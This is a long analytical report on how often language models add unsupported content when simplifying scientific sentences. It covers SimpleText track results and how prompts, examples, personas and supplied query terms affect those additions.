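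A third system summarised each abstract and then simplified the summary, and the check flagged 538 of its 666 outputs (81%). The alignment probably often failed to match a heavily reworded closing sentence. Runaway text is an unlikely explanation, because the outputs were only about half as long as their sources. Vendeville and colleagues call the check an imperfect proxy and note that long documents are difficult to align. They also report that the extra text increasingly consists of the model's commentary on its own work, which readers can recognise more easily than an invented finding.

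The table gives the counts for which both the model and the unit are known.

| Model | Rewrites counted | Share with an addition | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, two teams | 245 each | 0% and 55% | Unmatched sentence | Ermakova and colleagues, 2023 |
| GPT-4, four runs | 245 to 757 each | 0.4% to 1.6% | Unmatched sentence | Ermakova and colleagues, 2023 |
| GPT-3.5, eight runs | About 4,797 each | 0.7% to 1.0% | Unmatched sentence | Ermakova and colleagues, 2024 |
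| Llama 3 8B, three runs | 4,797 each | 2.7% to 10.2% | Unmatched sentence | Ermakova and colleagues, 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9,160 | 4.3% | Leftover sentence at the end | Vendeville and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 900 | About 1.1% | Human judges, against the source | Wu and Arase, 2024 |
| Control-T5 | 900 | About 4.8% | Human judges, against the source | Wu and Arase, 2024 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with translation | 500 | 8.2% | Human judges, against a reference | *Translate or Simplify First*, 2026 |

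Reported rates of unsupported content for GPT-3.5 include about 1% and about 8%. These do not conflict, because the higher rate comes from a harder task and from people who could notice a detail added inside a sentence. It is safer to compare models within one study than across studies. In one such comparison, GPT-4 produced 10 hallucinations and Control-T5 produced 43. Small samples can also miss unsupported content. In 2023 the check flagged none of 245 ChatGPT outputs, but if the true rate were 1.2%, a sample of that size would still contain no cases about one time in twenty.

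Every model in the table is at least a generation old, and research from 2026 has done little to update the figures. *Translate or Simplify First* tested nine models, including the newer GPT-5.4-Nano, but its annotators counted errors only in the outputs of GPT-3.5-Turbo. In *Simplify-This*, Cohen, Bul and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with specialised training on models of under a billion parameters. They scored the outputs with SARI, a readability formula and two measures of quality and similarity, and checked for outputs identical to the input, which is the opposite problem to adding content. They also asked 13 people which of two rewrites was better, but the answers don't show whether people rejected a rewrite for invented content or for clumsy wording.

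Condrey's run, made with Claude Sonnet 4, had the highest SARI of the sentence-level runs in the 2026 SimpleText track. The prompt told the model "Do NOT add explanations or new information". Condrey reports a SARI of 47.4 and a BLEU of 14.2, but neither score measures whether the model followed this instruction.

The rate of unsupported content in current models' rewrites therefore has to be inferred. The stronger models probably rarely invent whole sentences, since the check already flagged under 2% of GPT-4's outputs in 2023. Additions inside a sentence, such as Falcioni's nationality, are harder to estimate, because the automatic counts were not designed to find them and the human counts cover older models. Measuring the rate for a current model requires comparing a sample of its rewrites with their sources. Even if 100 sampled rewrites contained no unsupported content, the true rate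 could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

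## Choosing the instruction

Two teams can give the same model the same sentences and get very different amounts of unsupported content. The instruction may account for much of the difference, and it is the easiest thing for a user to change. For the University of Zurich's entry in the 2024 SimpleText track, the team ran Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 4,797 sentences with six prompts. The organisers' check for unmatched sentences flagged between 2% and 71% of the outputs, depending on the prompt.

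### The Zurich prompts

Michail, Andermatt and Fankhauser (2024), in *UZH_Pandas at SimpleText2024*, started from two plain instructions, one to simplify a scientific sentence "to make it more understandable for a general audience" and one to explain it as one would to a 5-year-old, in "simple words and concepts". Each also had a variant with definitions added to the simplification prompt. The model wrote these definitions in a separate session, where it picked up to five difficult terms and defined each in a sentence or two. The last two runs have "cot" in their names, for "chain of thought", a technique in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The short paper does not describe these runs, but the team's longer paper, *SimpleText Best of Labs in CLEF-2023* (Michail, Andermatt and Fankhauser, 2024), includes their prompts.

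The figures in the table are from Ermakova and colleagues. The flagged counts cover all 4,797 inputs, and the other columns cover the 578 test sentences. Length and number of sentences are relative to the source.

| Prompt | Flagged | Length | Sentences | Additions proportion | Grade level | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General audience | 166 (3%) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| 5-year-old | 2,607 (54%) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 5.9 | 34.9 |
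| General audience, definitions first | 79 (2%) | 1.93 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 21.4 | 38.3 |
| 5-year-old, definitions first | 365 (8%) | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 19.3 | 36.5 |
| General audience, "cot" | 2,915 (61%) | 3.44 | 2.67 | 0.76 | 13.7 | 39.6 |
| 5-year-old, "cot" | 3,383 (71%) | 4.73 | 6.25 | 0.89 | 6.4 | 38.0 |

Naming a 5-year-old as the audience raised the flagged share in all three pairs. But the flags mean something different in each pair, and none of the six percentages measures the rate of invented content.

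### Writing for a 5-year-old

The plain 5-year-old prompt produced single sentences about two-thirds as long as their sources. These outputs usually had no extra sentence to flag, so in most of the 2,607 cases the check must have failed to match the rewrite itself to its source.

Read literally, the rule means that all of these rewrites shared no words with their sources, which is unlikely. The whole group kept 22% of the source's words on average. If 54% of the group had kept none, the other 46% would have had to keep nearly half, more than the 38% kept by the general-audience rewrites. More likely, the software failed on sentences that shared only a few words with the source.

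A faithful rewrite can easily share almost no words with its source. One source in the test data describes the growing number of unmanned aerial vehicles in civilian and commercial use and the need for them to be autonomous. "More and more flying robots do jobs, so they have to steer themselves" is a fair version for a child, and the only word it shares with the source is "and".

Lost detail was probably the more common fault. The rewrites for a 5-year-old dropped 78% of the source's words, while the human references dropped 54%. Michail and colleagues concluded from the rewrites' very low grade level that the model was oversimplifying and had probably left out important details.

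Some of the flagged content may still be invented. People usually explain things to small children with comparisons, which can easily add claims. For example, a 2025 record described web cookies as "special tiny helpers". The prompt to write for a 5-year-old probably increased unsupported content, but by much less than the rise from 3% to 54% suggests.

### Definitions inside the sentence

The general-audience prompt with definitions had the lowest flagged share of the six, but its rewrites contained far more new material than the plain version's. They were nearly twice as long as their sources, and 69% of their words were new, or roughly 130 new words for every 100 words of source. The plain rewrites were shorter than their sources, so they had at most about 53 new words per 100 words of source.

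The check did not flag this material because Llama 3 put the definitions inside the rewritten sentence, among words that matched the source. This placement also explains the grade level of 21, since the formula gives longer sentences a higher grade. The team also used the two-step method with Alpaca, an older model, which put its explanations in a separate sentence. The check would probably have flagged much of that output, even if the definitions were the same. The low rates of 2% and 8% therefore depend largely on how the model divided its text into sentences.

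Nobody checked the definitions in this set-up. The same model chose the terms, defined them and added the definitions to the text, so a wrong definition would go straight into the rewrite. The prompt also specified definitions "in the context of" the source sentence. This helps with words that have several meanings, but it also makes the model more likely to guess how a particular study used a method.

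Readers may still prefer these rewrites. Michail and colleagues had a person choose the best rewrite for each of 50 sentences. About 38% of the choices came from the prompts with definitions, because they seemed to make complex terms clearer. Only 10% came from the plain 5-year-old prompt, whose rewrites seemed to lack important details. That would leave about half for the plain general-audience prompt. The sample is small, the team calls the judgments subjective, and the person may have preferred rewrites with clear definitions without checking that the definitions were correct.

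The team compared these choices with those of an automatic method that scores each candidate by how well it agrees with the others, using LENS, a measure trained on human ratings of simplifications. The method mostly selected the 5-year-old rewrites (58%) and agreed with the person only slightly more than chance (kappa = 0.14). The longer paper notes that LENS and SLE, another learned measure, give lower scores to more elaborate text, even when the explanations might help a reader.

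Such a selector can undo the effect of a careful prompt. The check flagged 48% of the outputs in a run that used SLE to choose between candidates. Those outputs were almost identical in length and grade level to the rewrites from the plain 5-year-old prompt, so SLE must have picked mostly those rewrites. In two other selection runs, with "cot" in their names, the check flagged 68% and 70%. It flagged 6% in a fourth selection run, labelled as using LENS, but those outputs were twice as long as their sources, so they probably came mostly from the prompts with definitions.

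### Explaining and reasoning

The outputs labelled "cot" are probably long because the team asked the model to explain complex terms, although the label and the length could also suggest that the model's reasoning had leaked into the text. The team called the prompts "Chain-of-Thought inspired" but did not ask the model to reason first. They instructed it to simplify the sentence by "integrating explanations of any complex terms directly within the text" and to produce a single coherent text.

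One would expect that instruction to produce outputs three to five times as long as the source. A scientific sentence may contain four or five technical terms, and a child needs an explanation of nearly all of them, including some that an adult would know. The 5-year-old version averaged more than six sentences for each source sentence, while the general version averaged fewer than three. The outputs may also include some reasoning or chatter, but the requested explanations are enough to account for the length.

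The 61% and 71% therefore mostly measure how often the model followed the instruction. Most of this material is still unsupported content, since the explanations came from the model's training and not from the source. A more capable model would probably explain more terms, and more accurately, so we shouldn't expect it to lower these figures.

The Zurich runs also don't show whether reasoning before rewriting adds or prevents unsupported content. The closest comparison is from the 2025 track, where the Llama system that planned each simplification before writing it added an extra final sentence about half as often as the one that didn't plan. The systems may have differed in other ways, so planning may not explain the whole difference. Anyone who asks for reasoning should have the model put it in a separate field and discard that field before publication.

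How a prompt divides the work can also matter. *Translate or Simplify First* compared several ways of combining simplification with translation, and two of them accounted for most of the additions. Annotators counted 14 with the "Direct" prompt, which apparently requested both at once, and 10 when the model simplified first and then translated. These counts are too small to show which of the two is worse.

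Some differences in prompt wording barely affect how many outputs the check flags. It flagged very few from any of Elsevier's eight GPT-3.5 runs in 2024, which tested prompts with and without examples. But the proportion of additions ranged from 0.23 to 0.45 across the runs, so the prompts changed how much new wording the model introduced.

### Long prompts, short prompts and personas

A longer prompt can forbid more, but the extra instructions may interfere with the main task. *THM@SimpleText 2025*, by a team at a German university of applied sciences, compared a long and a concise prompt on 9,160 short biomedical texts. Software first put square brackets around difficult terms, and both prompts told the model to "replace or explain" them. The long prompt also described the model as a simplification system without expertise in specific domains. It told the model not to simplify the text's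 structure or any difficult language other than scientific terms, and stressed that it should return only the rewritten texts.

The concise prompt had a higher SARI score than the longer one in all three matched comparisons. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, it scored 39.6 against 38.2. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it scored 29.3 against 25.9, and 27.6 against 25.2 when another model had first made the texts more complex. The team suspects that the extra instructions diluted the model's attention.

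A simpler possible explanation is that the long prompt forbade changes that human editors make routinely, and SARI rewards a system for making the same changes as the editors. The comparison also cannot show which prompt led to fewer unsupported additions, because they barely affect SARI scores. In one example, the source says that for every nine people treated with haloperidol instead of olanzapine, one fewer would have an important improvement in quality of life. With both prompts, GPT-4.1-nano added that haloperidol is "a medication used for mental health conditions" and described olanzapine as another mental health drug. Both statements are true, and both prompts had invited them, but neither is in the source.

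Other evidence on prompt length is mixed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), a pilot study, found that a slightly more complex instruction made summaries of scientific abstracts less similar in meaning to the originals. Summaries leave things out by design, so this may not carry over to rewriting. Gallina, Jiménez and Huet (2025), in *University of Avignon at the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Track*, got their best results for whole abstracts from prompts based on human-written guidelines. Condrey also used a detailed list of rules in the run that led the 2026 sentence-level task. The content of the extra instructions probably matters more than their number.

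The THM team's other prompts gave the model different roles, and their outputs for the haloperidol sentence show how much content a role can add. One prompt told the model to act as an expert explaining the texts to non-experts at a conference. The output is several times as long as the source. It opens with "Okay, everyone, let's look at this statement", calls haloperidol an older type of medication and olanzapine a newer one, and explains what the result means. The conclusion is a fair reading of the source, but the source has no information about the drugs' ages.

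Another prompt told the model to act as a translator of technical language and to change nothing outside the brackets. The rest of the sentence stayed almost word for word the same. But restricting where a model may edit does not restrict what it writes there. In this case, the model replaced "haloperidol" with "a strong, older antipsychotic medication", which omits the drug's name and adds two unsupported adjectives.

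On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the conference prompt had the highest SARI of all the team's simplification prompts (32.3), and the translator prompt had the lowest (20.5). Someone choosing by SARI alone would have picked the conference prompt, even though it produced a speech.

### Examples in the prompt

Examples are part of the instruction, and a model may copy habits in them that the prompt's author never noticed. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2024), in *UBONLP Report on the SimpleText Track at CLEF 2024*, gave the small model Phi-3 mini two prompts with one worked example each. The first called for a list of "all the smallest logic propositions" in a text, and its example split one sentence about the whistleblower Edward Snowden into six very short ones. The team deliberately overdid the splitting because models usually split too little.

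Outputs from this prompt averaged 18 times the length of their sources, and the organisers' check flagged 43% of them. The model sometimes finished its list, wrote the marker that introduces a new text and invented a text to follow it. One output repeats the Snowden sentence from the example. Another is a column of numbers that rises in steps of 0.5 to 236.

The second prompt was to replace complicated words with simpler synonyms, and it produced far fewer faulty outputs. In a test on 893 training sentences, the team filtered out obviously faulty outputs, such as those with repeated sentences or more than six times as many characters as the source. This removed 28% of the outputs from the list prompt but only 7% from the synonym prompt. For whole abstracts, it removed 10% and 4% respectively, which fits the idea that a model is more likely to write too much when the source is short.

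A model asked for a list has no obvious place to stop, whereas one asked to replace the hard words in a text can stop where the source ends. The list instruction was only part of the cause, since the same model also ran on past its answer in a different task that used the same home-made markers to separate questions from answers. Software that stopped the model at the first such marker would have removed much of the excess without changing the instruction.

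The example in the synonym prompt itself contains unsupported content. Its source sentence is about rabbits that feed on young, tender growth in spring. The sample answer changes this to young and soft plants and adds "or on young transplants", which is not in the source. A model that follows the example could add details too. Vendeville and colleagues did not study the effect of this phrase, and it may have had none, but it is worth checking every example against its source before using it.

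Condrey's seven examples are closer to what a careful user would want. They come from Cochrane's plain-language summaries, and several show the model what to remove or leave alone. One removes the statistics in brackets but keeps the numbers of studies and participants. Another changes "dyspareunia (difficult or painful sexual intercourse)" to "pain during sex", which uses the source's definition. Others hardly change sentences that were already simple enough.

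Even so, one of the replacements recommended in Condrey's prompt, "side effects" for "adverse events", is risky. In a clinical trial, an adverse event is any medical problem during the study, whatever the cause, while a side effect is something the treatment caused. A model that follows the rule can therefore add a causal claim to a sentence that only reported what happened. Replacing "RCTs" (randomised controlled trials) with "studies", as the prompt also recommends, is safer because it removes information without adding a claim.

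### Telling the model to add nothing

An explicit ban on adding information often fails when another part of the prompt encourages additions. All six Zurich prompts included a ban. The general-audience prompt told the model to return only the simplified sentence, "without any additional information", and the others had nearly the same wording. The flagged share still ranged from 2% to 71%. In the "cot" prompts, the ban came straight after a request for explanations, and the outputs show that the model followed the request rather than the ban.

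The wording may also be too vague. When "without any additional information" follows "return only the simplified sentence", a model could easily treat it as a ban on comments before or after the sentence rather than on new facts within it. A clearer ban would name the additions to avoid, such as causes, purposes, examples, results and conclusions. Even that may not be enough, since the models tested for *The GDN-CC Dataset* often added conclusions despite a specific ban.

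Condrey's ban on explanations and new information is more direct, and no request to explain conflicts with it. Other rules support the ban by requiring the model to keep most of the same words, leave simple words alone and keep the sentence at roughly its original length. The outputs averaged 73% of the source's length, so they had little room for extra sentences.

The ban does not fully explain that result. Condrey generated five candidates for each sentence and chose one using a formula that gave the greatest weight to keeping the source's words. The formula also favoured candidates between 55% and 85% of the source's length, so it would usually have selected a shorter rewrite over an expansive one, whatever the prompt. Measuring the effect of the ban itself would require running the same prompt with and without the ban, skipping the selection step and having people compare the outputs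 with their sources.

A maximum length helps prevent extra sentences but not small changes of meaning, since a false adjective is only one word. A minimum length is riskier, because a model that has already included everything in a short source can reach the minimum only by adding something. The SHROOM organisers provoked hallucinations in much the same way.

Restrictions also have a drawback, because a model can satisfy them by returning the source unchanged, and weak models often do. Cohen and colleagues tested ten prompts on their small models, including some that stressed preserving the content. In the settings that scored best on LENS, the model had often copied more than half of the sentences exactly. A user who tightens the instruction should therefore count unchanged outputs as well as additions.

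### Three sample instructions

The following instructions are illustrations and not tested prompts, but each resembles one or more of the prompts above.

The instruction "Explain this sentence to a 5-year-old" encourages a model to make comparisons, change the vocabulary completely and leave out most details. It suits a classroom activity in which a teacher reads the result first. It is a poor choice for research findings because even a faithful output shares so few words with the source that it is hard to check.

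The instruction "Rewrite this sentence for a general audience and explain any technical terms" encourages the model to add definitions from its training, and the rewrite may grow to two or three times the length of the source. Readers may well prefer the longer version, but someone has to check each definition. This is easier if the instruction also asks for the definitions in a separate list after the rewrite. The rewritten sentence can then stay close to the source, and an editor can delete a doubtful definition without changing the sentence.

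A user who cannot check every output should start with this instruction: "Rewrite this sentence in plainer words for an adult who does not work in this field. State only what the sentence states. Do not add causes, purposes, examples, results or conclusions. If you cannot replace a term without adding information, keep the term. Return one sentence, no longer than the original." It is likely to leave some jargon in place and some sentences almost unchanged, but a reader can look up an unfamiliar term and cannot tell when a result has been invented. The model may also choose a near-synonym with a different meaning, as with "side effects".

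## What happens when a query term is supplied

In one SimpleText record, the query is "drones", but the source sentence instead uses "unmanned aerial vehicles", describing their growing number in civilian and commercial activities and the increased need for autonomy in these systems. The human reference begins "Drones are increasingly used in the civilian and commercial domain" and adds that they "need to be autonomous". Ermakova and colleagues also print the output of one of Elsevier's GPT-3.5 runs, which begins "As more and more drones are used for civilian and commercial purposes" and describes a growing need for them "to operate independently".

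In the human version, 7 of the 15 words (47%) do not occur in the source, compared with 13 of 22 (59%) in the model's version. Neither version contains unsupported content, because all the changes are rewording. For example, "drone" is the everyday name for an unmanned aerial vehicle.

The model could not have taken the word from the query. Capari, Azarbonyad and colleagues, the team behind Elsevier's 2024 entry, give their prompts in full in *Enhancing Scientific Document Simplification through Adaptive Retrieval and Generative Models*. The prompt for this run contains the sentence and an instruction to replace "scientific jargon with everyday language", but no query. GPT-3.5 must have learned the everyday name in training. A query word in a rewrite is therefore not always an error, and it does not prove that the query had any effect.

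### How a query term gets into a rewrite

A query term in the prompt usually makes the rewrite more likely to include the term's words and other words that often appear near them in the training data. The effect depends on what the source text already contains.

In the sentence about unmanned aerial vehicles, the model can use "drones" as a synonym without adding a claim. The query may even help, because a person who searched for "drones" will probably understand that word.

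Now suppose the query is still "drones", but the source does not mention them: "The new method cut the time needed to inspect a bridge from five days to two." The model has nothing to rename, so it can use the query term only by adding information. It might write "Drones have cut the time needed to inspect a bridge from five days to two." This sentence is fluent and believable, since engineers do inspect bridges with drones, but the method could just as well use fixed sensors or a new way of scheduling the work.

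Some real records have the same kind of gap. One source in the track's training data begins "Four major capabilities were identified" and ends with the claim that each capability develops through the use of "the tools". Its query is "digital marketing". A model could easily fill the gap and write that digital marketing tools help companies develop four skills. That may be correct, but the source sentence mentions neither marketing nor companies. The human reference leaves the sentence unchanged.

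A query term can also make the model recall a definition. Given "drones", it might open the bridge sentence with "Drones are aircraft without a pilot on board", which is true but irrelevant. A recalled definition may then lead to a false claim. *Overview of the CLEF 2022 SimpleText Task 3* (Ermakova, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the source describes how researchers adapted their software platform, Opal, to run on a handheld computer called the Sharp Zaurus. The rewrite first correctly defines the Zaurus as a personal digital assistant "developed by Sharp", but then claims that it "is based on the Opal agent-based platform", which reverses the relationship. The overview does not mention whether the system had received the query, so the example shows only how a definition can lead to a false claim.

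The associations can go well beyond a definition. In *AIIR Lab Systems for CLEF 2024 SimpleText*, Largey, Maarefdoust and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3 to expand short queries to improve a search. For "drones", the model also received the Guardian article behind the query, which is about British plans to buy military drones after Azerbaijan's success with them, and it returned "UK military drones Nagorno-Karabakh conflict Azerbaijan Armenia". But the source sentence in the "drones" record is explicitly about civilian and commercial use. A rewriting prompt that included the expanded query would give the model several military terms to work into a sentence about civilian aircraft. "Drones" alone would probably have a weaker effect, because the team had asked for extra context and supplied the article.

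Finally, the model may treat the query as a question to answer. Some SimpleText queries are questions, such as "How many training per week for hypertrophy?" (hypertrophy is muscle growth). One source for this query reports that studies found a significant effect in favour of training more often, but that the difference between one day a week and three or more was modest. A model answering the query might write "Train at least three times a week to build muscle," although the source only reports a comparison and makes no recommendation. The human reference keeps the comparison and the remark that the difference was small.

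### Why anyone would supply the query

A query can help a model decide which details to keep. The 2022 organisers called the task "query biased" simplification, and their judges counted the loss of essential details "with regard to a query" as an error. They rated the severity of that error 4 out of 7, compared with 3 for inserting false or unsupported information and 1 for inserting details the query did not require. Teams that wanted to do well with these judges therefore had a reason to show their models the query, and less reason to avoid a few extra details.

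The severity scale suits a reader who wants an answer to a search better than one who wants to know what a study found, because an invented finding can do the second reader more harm than a missing detail. Selecting content by query can also distort a source without adding any words. If a model shortens the sentence on training by dropping the remark that the difference was modest, the sentence answers the query more directly but makes the benefit sound larger than the source does.

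### Rewrites with and without the query

The most direct test would be to rewrite the same passages twice with the same model and instruction, once with the query and once without. Four teams in the track describe their set-ups in enough detail to show where they used the query, but none ran this test.

Three of the four used the query only to search for passages. Largey and colleagues' rewriting prompts contain an instruction and the text. None of Elsevier's eight simplification prompts includes the query, although the team put it in a prompt that generated search terms. Mann and Mikulandric (2024), in *CLEF 2024 SimpleText Tasks 1-3*, also left the query out when they told Llama 2 that it was "a scientific journalist who popularizes scientific results" and had it simplify "the following text".

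Only Hou and Qin (2023), in *An Evaluation of MUSS and T5 Models in Scientific Sentence Simplification*, gave their models the query. They are the University of Zurich team that reported adding "the original request". They further trained T5, a general text-to-text model, and MUSS, a model built for simplification, on the track's 648 pairs of source and reference. To keep each rewrite on topic, they appended the query to the source with the words "related to".

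The table shows how much new wording these teams' runs contained and how often the organisers' check for unmatched sentences flagged them.

| Team | Model | Query in the rewriting input | Additions proportion | Flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capari and colleagues, eight runs | GPT-3.5 | No | 0.23 to 0.45 | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| Largey and colleagues, three runs | Llama 3 8B | No | 0.48 to 0.60 | 2.7% to 10.2% |
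| Mann and Mikulandric, one run | Llama 2 13B | No | 0.73 | No count |
| Hou and Qin, three runs | MUSS and T5 | Yes | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.4% to 1.2% |

The runs with the query have the smallest share of new words, but this does not mean that a query prevents additions, because the models, instructions and test sentences also differ. The Llama 2 figure comes from only 25 training sentences, for which the outputs averaged nearly four times the length of their sources. The team wrote a function to delete openings such as "Hey there!" and "As a scientific journalist". The journalist role may account for much of the extra text. The Llama 2 run did not include a query, so a model can add a great deal without one.

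A fairer comparison is with other T5 models from the same year, tested on the same 245 sentences. Five teams submitted runs made with SimpleT5, a version of T5, and Ermakova and colleagues do not mention a query for any of them. These runs had additions proportions of 0.09 or 0.10, and the check flagged none of their outputs. Hou and Qin's T5 run, which used the query, had an additions proportion of 0.09 and one flagged output. A single flagged output assigned at random to one of these six runs would land in the run with the query one time in six, so this is no evidence of harm.

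The comparison also cannot rule out harm. The teams may have trained their models differently, and two nearly identical T5 runs from a team in Cologne had 11 flagged outputs each, again with no mention of a query. The check would also have missed smaller additions, such as "digital marketing tools" in place of "the tools".

### A model that learned to drop the query

Hou and Qin's results may be weak evidence about chatbots, because their models were trained on pairs that showed how to handle the query. In both pairs they print, the input ends with a phrase such as "related to digital marketing" that the human reference leaves out. The references were written to simplify the original sentence, so few would have repeated the added phrase. After training on 648 such pairs, a model could learn to delete everything after "related to".

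The eight outputs that Hou and Qin print, four from each model, fit this explanation because none ends with the added phrase. The shortest source is "Though decompression is not required", which leaves a model a lot of room to add a topic. T5 wrote "Decompression is not required" and MUSS wrote "There is no need for decompression, though". Neither model added what was being decompressed or why.

The models also had little opportunity to add anything. They mostly copied their sources, with a similarity score of 0.91 or 0.92 out of 1, and codes in the input set targets for the length of the output and how closely it should match the source. The training seems to have transferred poorly, with SARI scores of 76 to 80 on the training sentences but only 24 to 28 on new ones. No run left out the query, so it is impossible to tell whether the models had learned to drop it or would have copied the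 source anyway.

A chatbot that receives an instruction, a source and a query has not had this training. It has to infer from the prompt what the query is for, and the prompt may not make that clear. The phrase "related to" could add to the confusion, because it turns the query into part of the sentence. A model that kept "related to digital marketing" would be faithful to its input but would add something to the original source. A checker would miss the addition if it compared the rewrite with the model's input instead of the original sentence.

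### What the track's error counts can show

The human judges' counts from 2023 cannot measure the effect of supplying a query, because most of the teams whose outputs they judged apparently did not supply one. The full names of two error labels, for unnecessary details and for missing essential ones, include the words "with regard to a query", but this phrase describes how the judges decided which details mattered.

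One example from the same year shows how hard it is to trace an addition to its cause. The source describes a study of schoolchildren who used mobile devices to learn about the plants on their campus. The rewrite is about smart homes and how to "get the most out of powerful pdas". Neither homes nor PDAs (personal digital assistants) appear in the source.

If the system received a query about digital assistants, the word "PDAs" could easily have come from the query. It could also have come from another source sentence in the same set of examples, which mentions PDAs and is also about learning with mobile devices. The two sentences may come from one abstract, and the system may have processed them together. A system trained on SimpleText data could also have picked up the word there, because PDAs are common in that data. Ermakova and colleagues do not identify the system or its input, so any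 of these explanations is possible.

The 2022 counts have a different weakness. Of the 2,276 rewrites that the judges assessed for 11 queries, 1,280 (56%) were for "digital assistant", an unusual query because its meaning has changed. In many older abstracts it means a handheld computer, but the query came from recent journalism, where it usually means a voice assistant such as Siri. Even if every team had supplied the query, the results would mostly have reflected the effect of one ambiguous term.

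Largey and colleagues print a source text that shows how supplying a query term could produce a misleading rewrite. The text describes a project to develop a talking device for blind people from ordinary handheld computers, with "Personal Digital Assistant" in brackets. In their three Llama 3 runs, which did not include the query, the model always wrote "handheld computers" and left out the bracketed term. With "digital assistant" in the prompt, a model might have called the device "a digital assistant for blind people". A reader today would probably picture a device that answers spoken questions, but counting new words would not reveal the problem because both "digital" and "assistant" are in the source.

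### Evidence from invented medical terms

Some evidence from other tasks suggests that models readily build on the terms in a prompt. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave six language models 300 short clinical cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a nonexistent disease, physical sign or laboratory test. The models accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the set-up.

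Adding a caution to the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, it fell from 53% to 23%. The invented term was still in the prompt, so the caution must have changed how the models handled it. This suggests that a clear instruction could also reduce the effect of a query term, but not eliminate it.

The study did not test rewriting. Its invented detail was part of the case itself, whereas a query term is separate from the source. To be faithful, a rewrite of such a case would have to repeat the invented disease, and it would add unsupported content only if it included symptoms or treatments that the case did not mention. The study also tested whether the models would recognise something false, but most query terms refer to real things. Knowing that drones exist, for example, does not help a model determine whether the bridge inspectors used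 them. A rewriting prompt would instead need to caution the model to check whether the source supports the term.

A query would probably cause additions in rewriting much less often than the 50% to 82% found with clinical questions, but there is no measurement from which to calculate the rate. A model answering a clinical question is expected to explain the case and draw on its medical knowledge, while a model rewriting a text is normally told to stay with the source.

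### Evidence from the wording of questions

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, examined whether some kinds of question are more likely to get a wrong answer from a language model. They used 369,837 questions from 13 collections and recorded 17 features of each, such as whether it was specific and whether it could be answered from the available context. They had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question and scored every answer with a formula that gave most weight to another model's judgment. They called a question "safe" if none of the six answers counted as a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did.

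Lack of specificity had the strongest link with risk. Questions without concrete details or a precise aim had 2.38 times the odds of falling into a riskier category, after allowing for the other features. If 20% of specific questions were risky, for example, about 37% of vague ones would be. Questions that could be answered from the context had 0.33 times the odds of those that could not, which would correspond to a risk of about 8% rather than 20%.

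A bare query such as "drones" contains no question and doesn't indicate what the user wants. Watson and colleagues recommend stating the purpose explicitly, with a verb such as "summarize" or "extract", and specifying which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. They think this matters most for short, open-ended prompts. Both recommendations would help with the query "digital assistant", which is ambiguous and has no stated purpose.

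These results are only weak evidence about rewriting. In the study, the question was the whole request, whereas a rewriting prompt combines the query with an instruction and a source. The researchers also counted wrong answers, but unsupported content in a rewrite can be true. The study is observational, so vague questions may be harder for other reasons, and the researchers did not test whether making a question more specific improved the answer. They had enough comparable questions to estimate the effect of specificity with some confidence, but not the effect of answerability, which they treat only as an association.

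The results also varied by task. Longer questions were riskier when the model had to write its own answer, but the risk stayed low at any question length when it had to extract the answer from a passage. Rewriting is like extraction because the passage supplies the content, but it is also like free writing because the model chooses the words. A query might therefore do little harm when the model is told to keep strictly to the source, and more when it is told to explain.

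The researchers recorded whether each question suited the type of task in which it appeared. This seems to be the feature most relevant to a badly matched query, although a mismatch between a question and a task is different from one between a query and a source. The results were mixed. Mismatched questions tended to be riskier, but in the regression reported with the main results, which controlled for the other features, their odds were slightly lower than those for the rest (odds ratio 0.94). Some of the other analyses still showed a higher risk.

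### Three explanations

If a query term does cause additions, it may be because models treat everything in the prompt as relevant. People usually include information because they want it used, and most of the text that models learn from follows this pattern. The Mount Sinai results fit this explanation, since the models built on details that they could have flagged as doubtful. Capari and colleagues suspect that another extra input, the surrounding abstract, may similarly draw the model's attention away from the sentence. But a caution reduced the tendency considerably, and Hou and Qin's training may have removed it, so it can be changed.

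Another possible reason is that the instruction does not explain what the query term is for. Even researchers working with the SimpleText data understood the term in different ways. The organisers changed their description of the field after 2022, and Hou and Qin describe the query as the topic of the article containing the sentence, although the query originally came from a search based on a newspaper story. A model that receives only "Query: drones" has even less information than these researchers had. It could reasonably treat the query as a topic to mention, a term to define or a question to answer.

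The third explanation is that the passage matched the query poorly. This is common with single sentences, even when the search worked well, because every sentence in a retrieved abstract is paired with the same query. In the image-enlargement abstract, for example, the sentence about the experimental results is unrelated to its query.

A poor match cannot cause an addition by itself, because the model also has to use the term. The two parts combine as follows:

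share of rewrites with an unsupported query term = share that use the term × share of those uses that the source does not support

As a hypothetical example, if a model includes the query term in 40 of 100 rewrites, and the source does not support it in 10 of those 40, the share of rewrites with an unsupported query term is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10%. The second factor is zero for the sentence about unmanned aerial vehicles, because the source supports every use of "drones", and one for the bridge sentence, where every use of the query term is an error. A model may also use a term less often when it obviously does not fit. The riskiest queries would then be those that almost fit, such as "digital assistant" for a handheld computer.

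The first two explanations are about how often the model uses the term, while a poor match determines whether that use is an error, so all three could be true at once. Their predictions differ, and a test with and without the query could check them. If models treat every input as relevant, clearly stating the query's purpose should make little difference. If the unclear purpose is the main problem, stating it clearly should prevent most of the additions. If poor matches are the cause, the additions should be concentrated in sentences that have little to do with their queries.

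The query term's unclear purpose is probably the most useful explanation to act on, and the problem is easy to fix. This explanation fits the effect of the caution in the Mount Sinai study and, more loosely, the link between vague questions and wrong answers. The instruction could tell the model to use the term only as another name for something the source already mentions. Banning the term would rule out "drones" as a plain name for unmanned aerial vehicles. However, leaving the query out may lose very little, since GPT-3.5 produced the word "drones" without it.

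## Removing extra inputs and testing the effect

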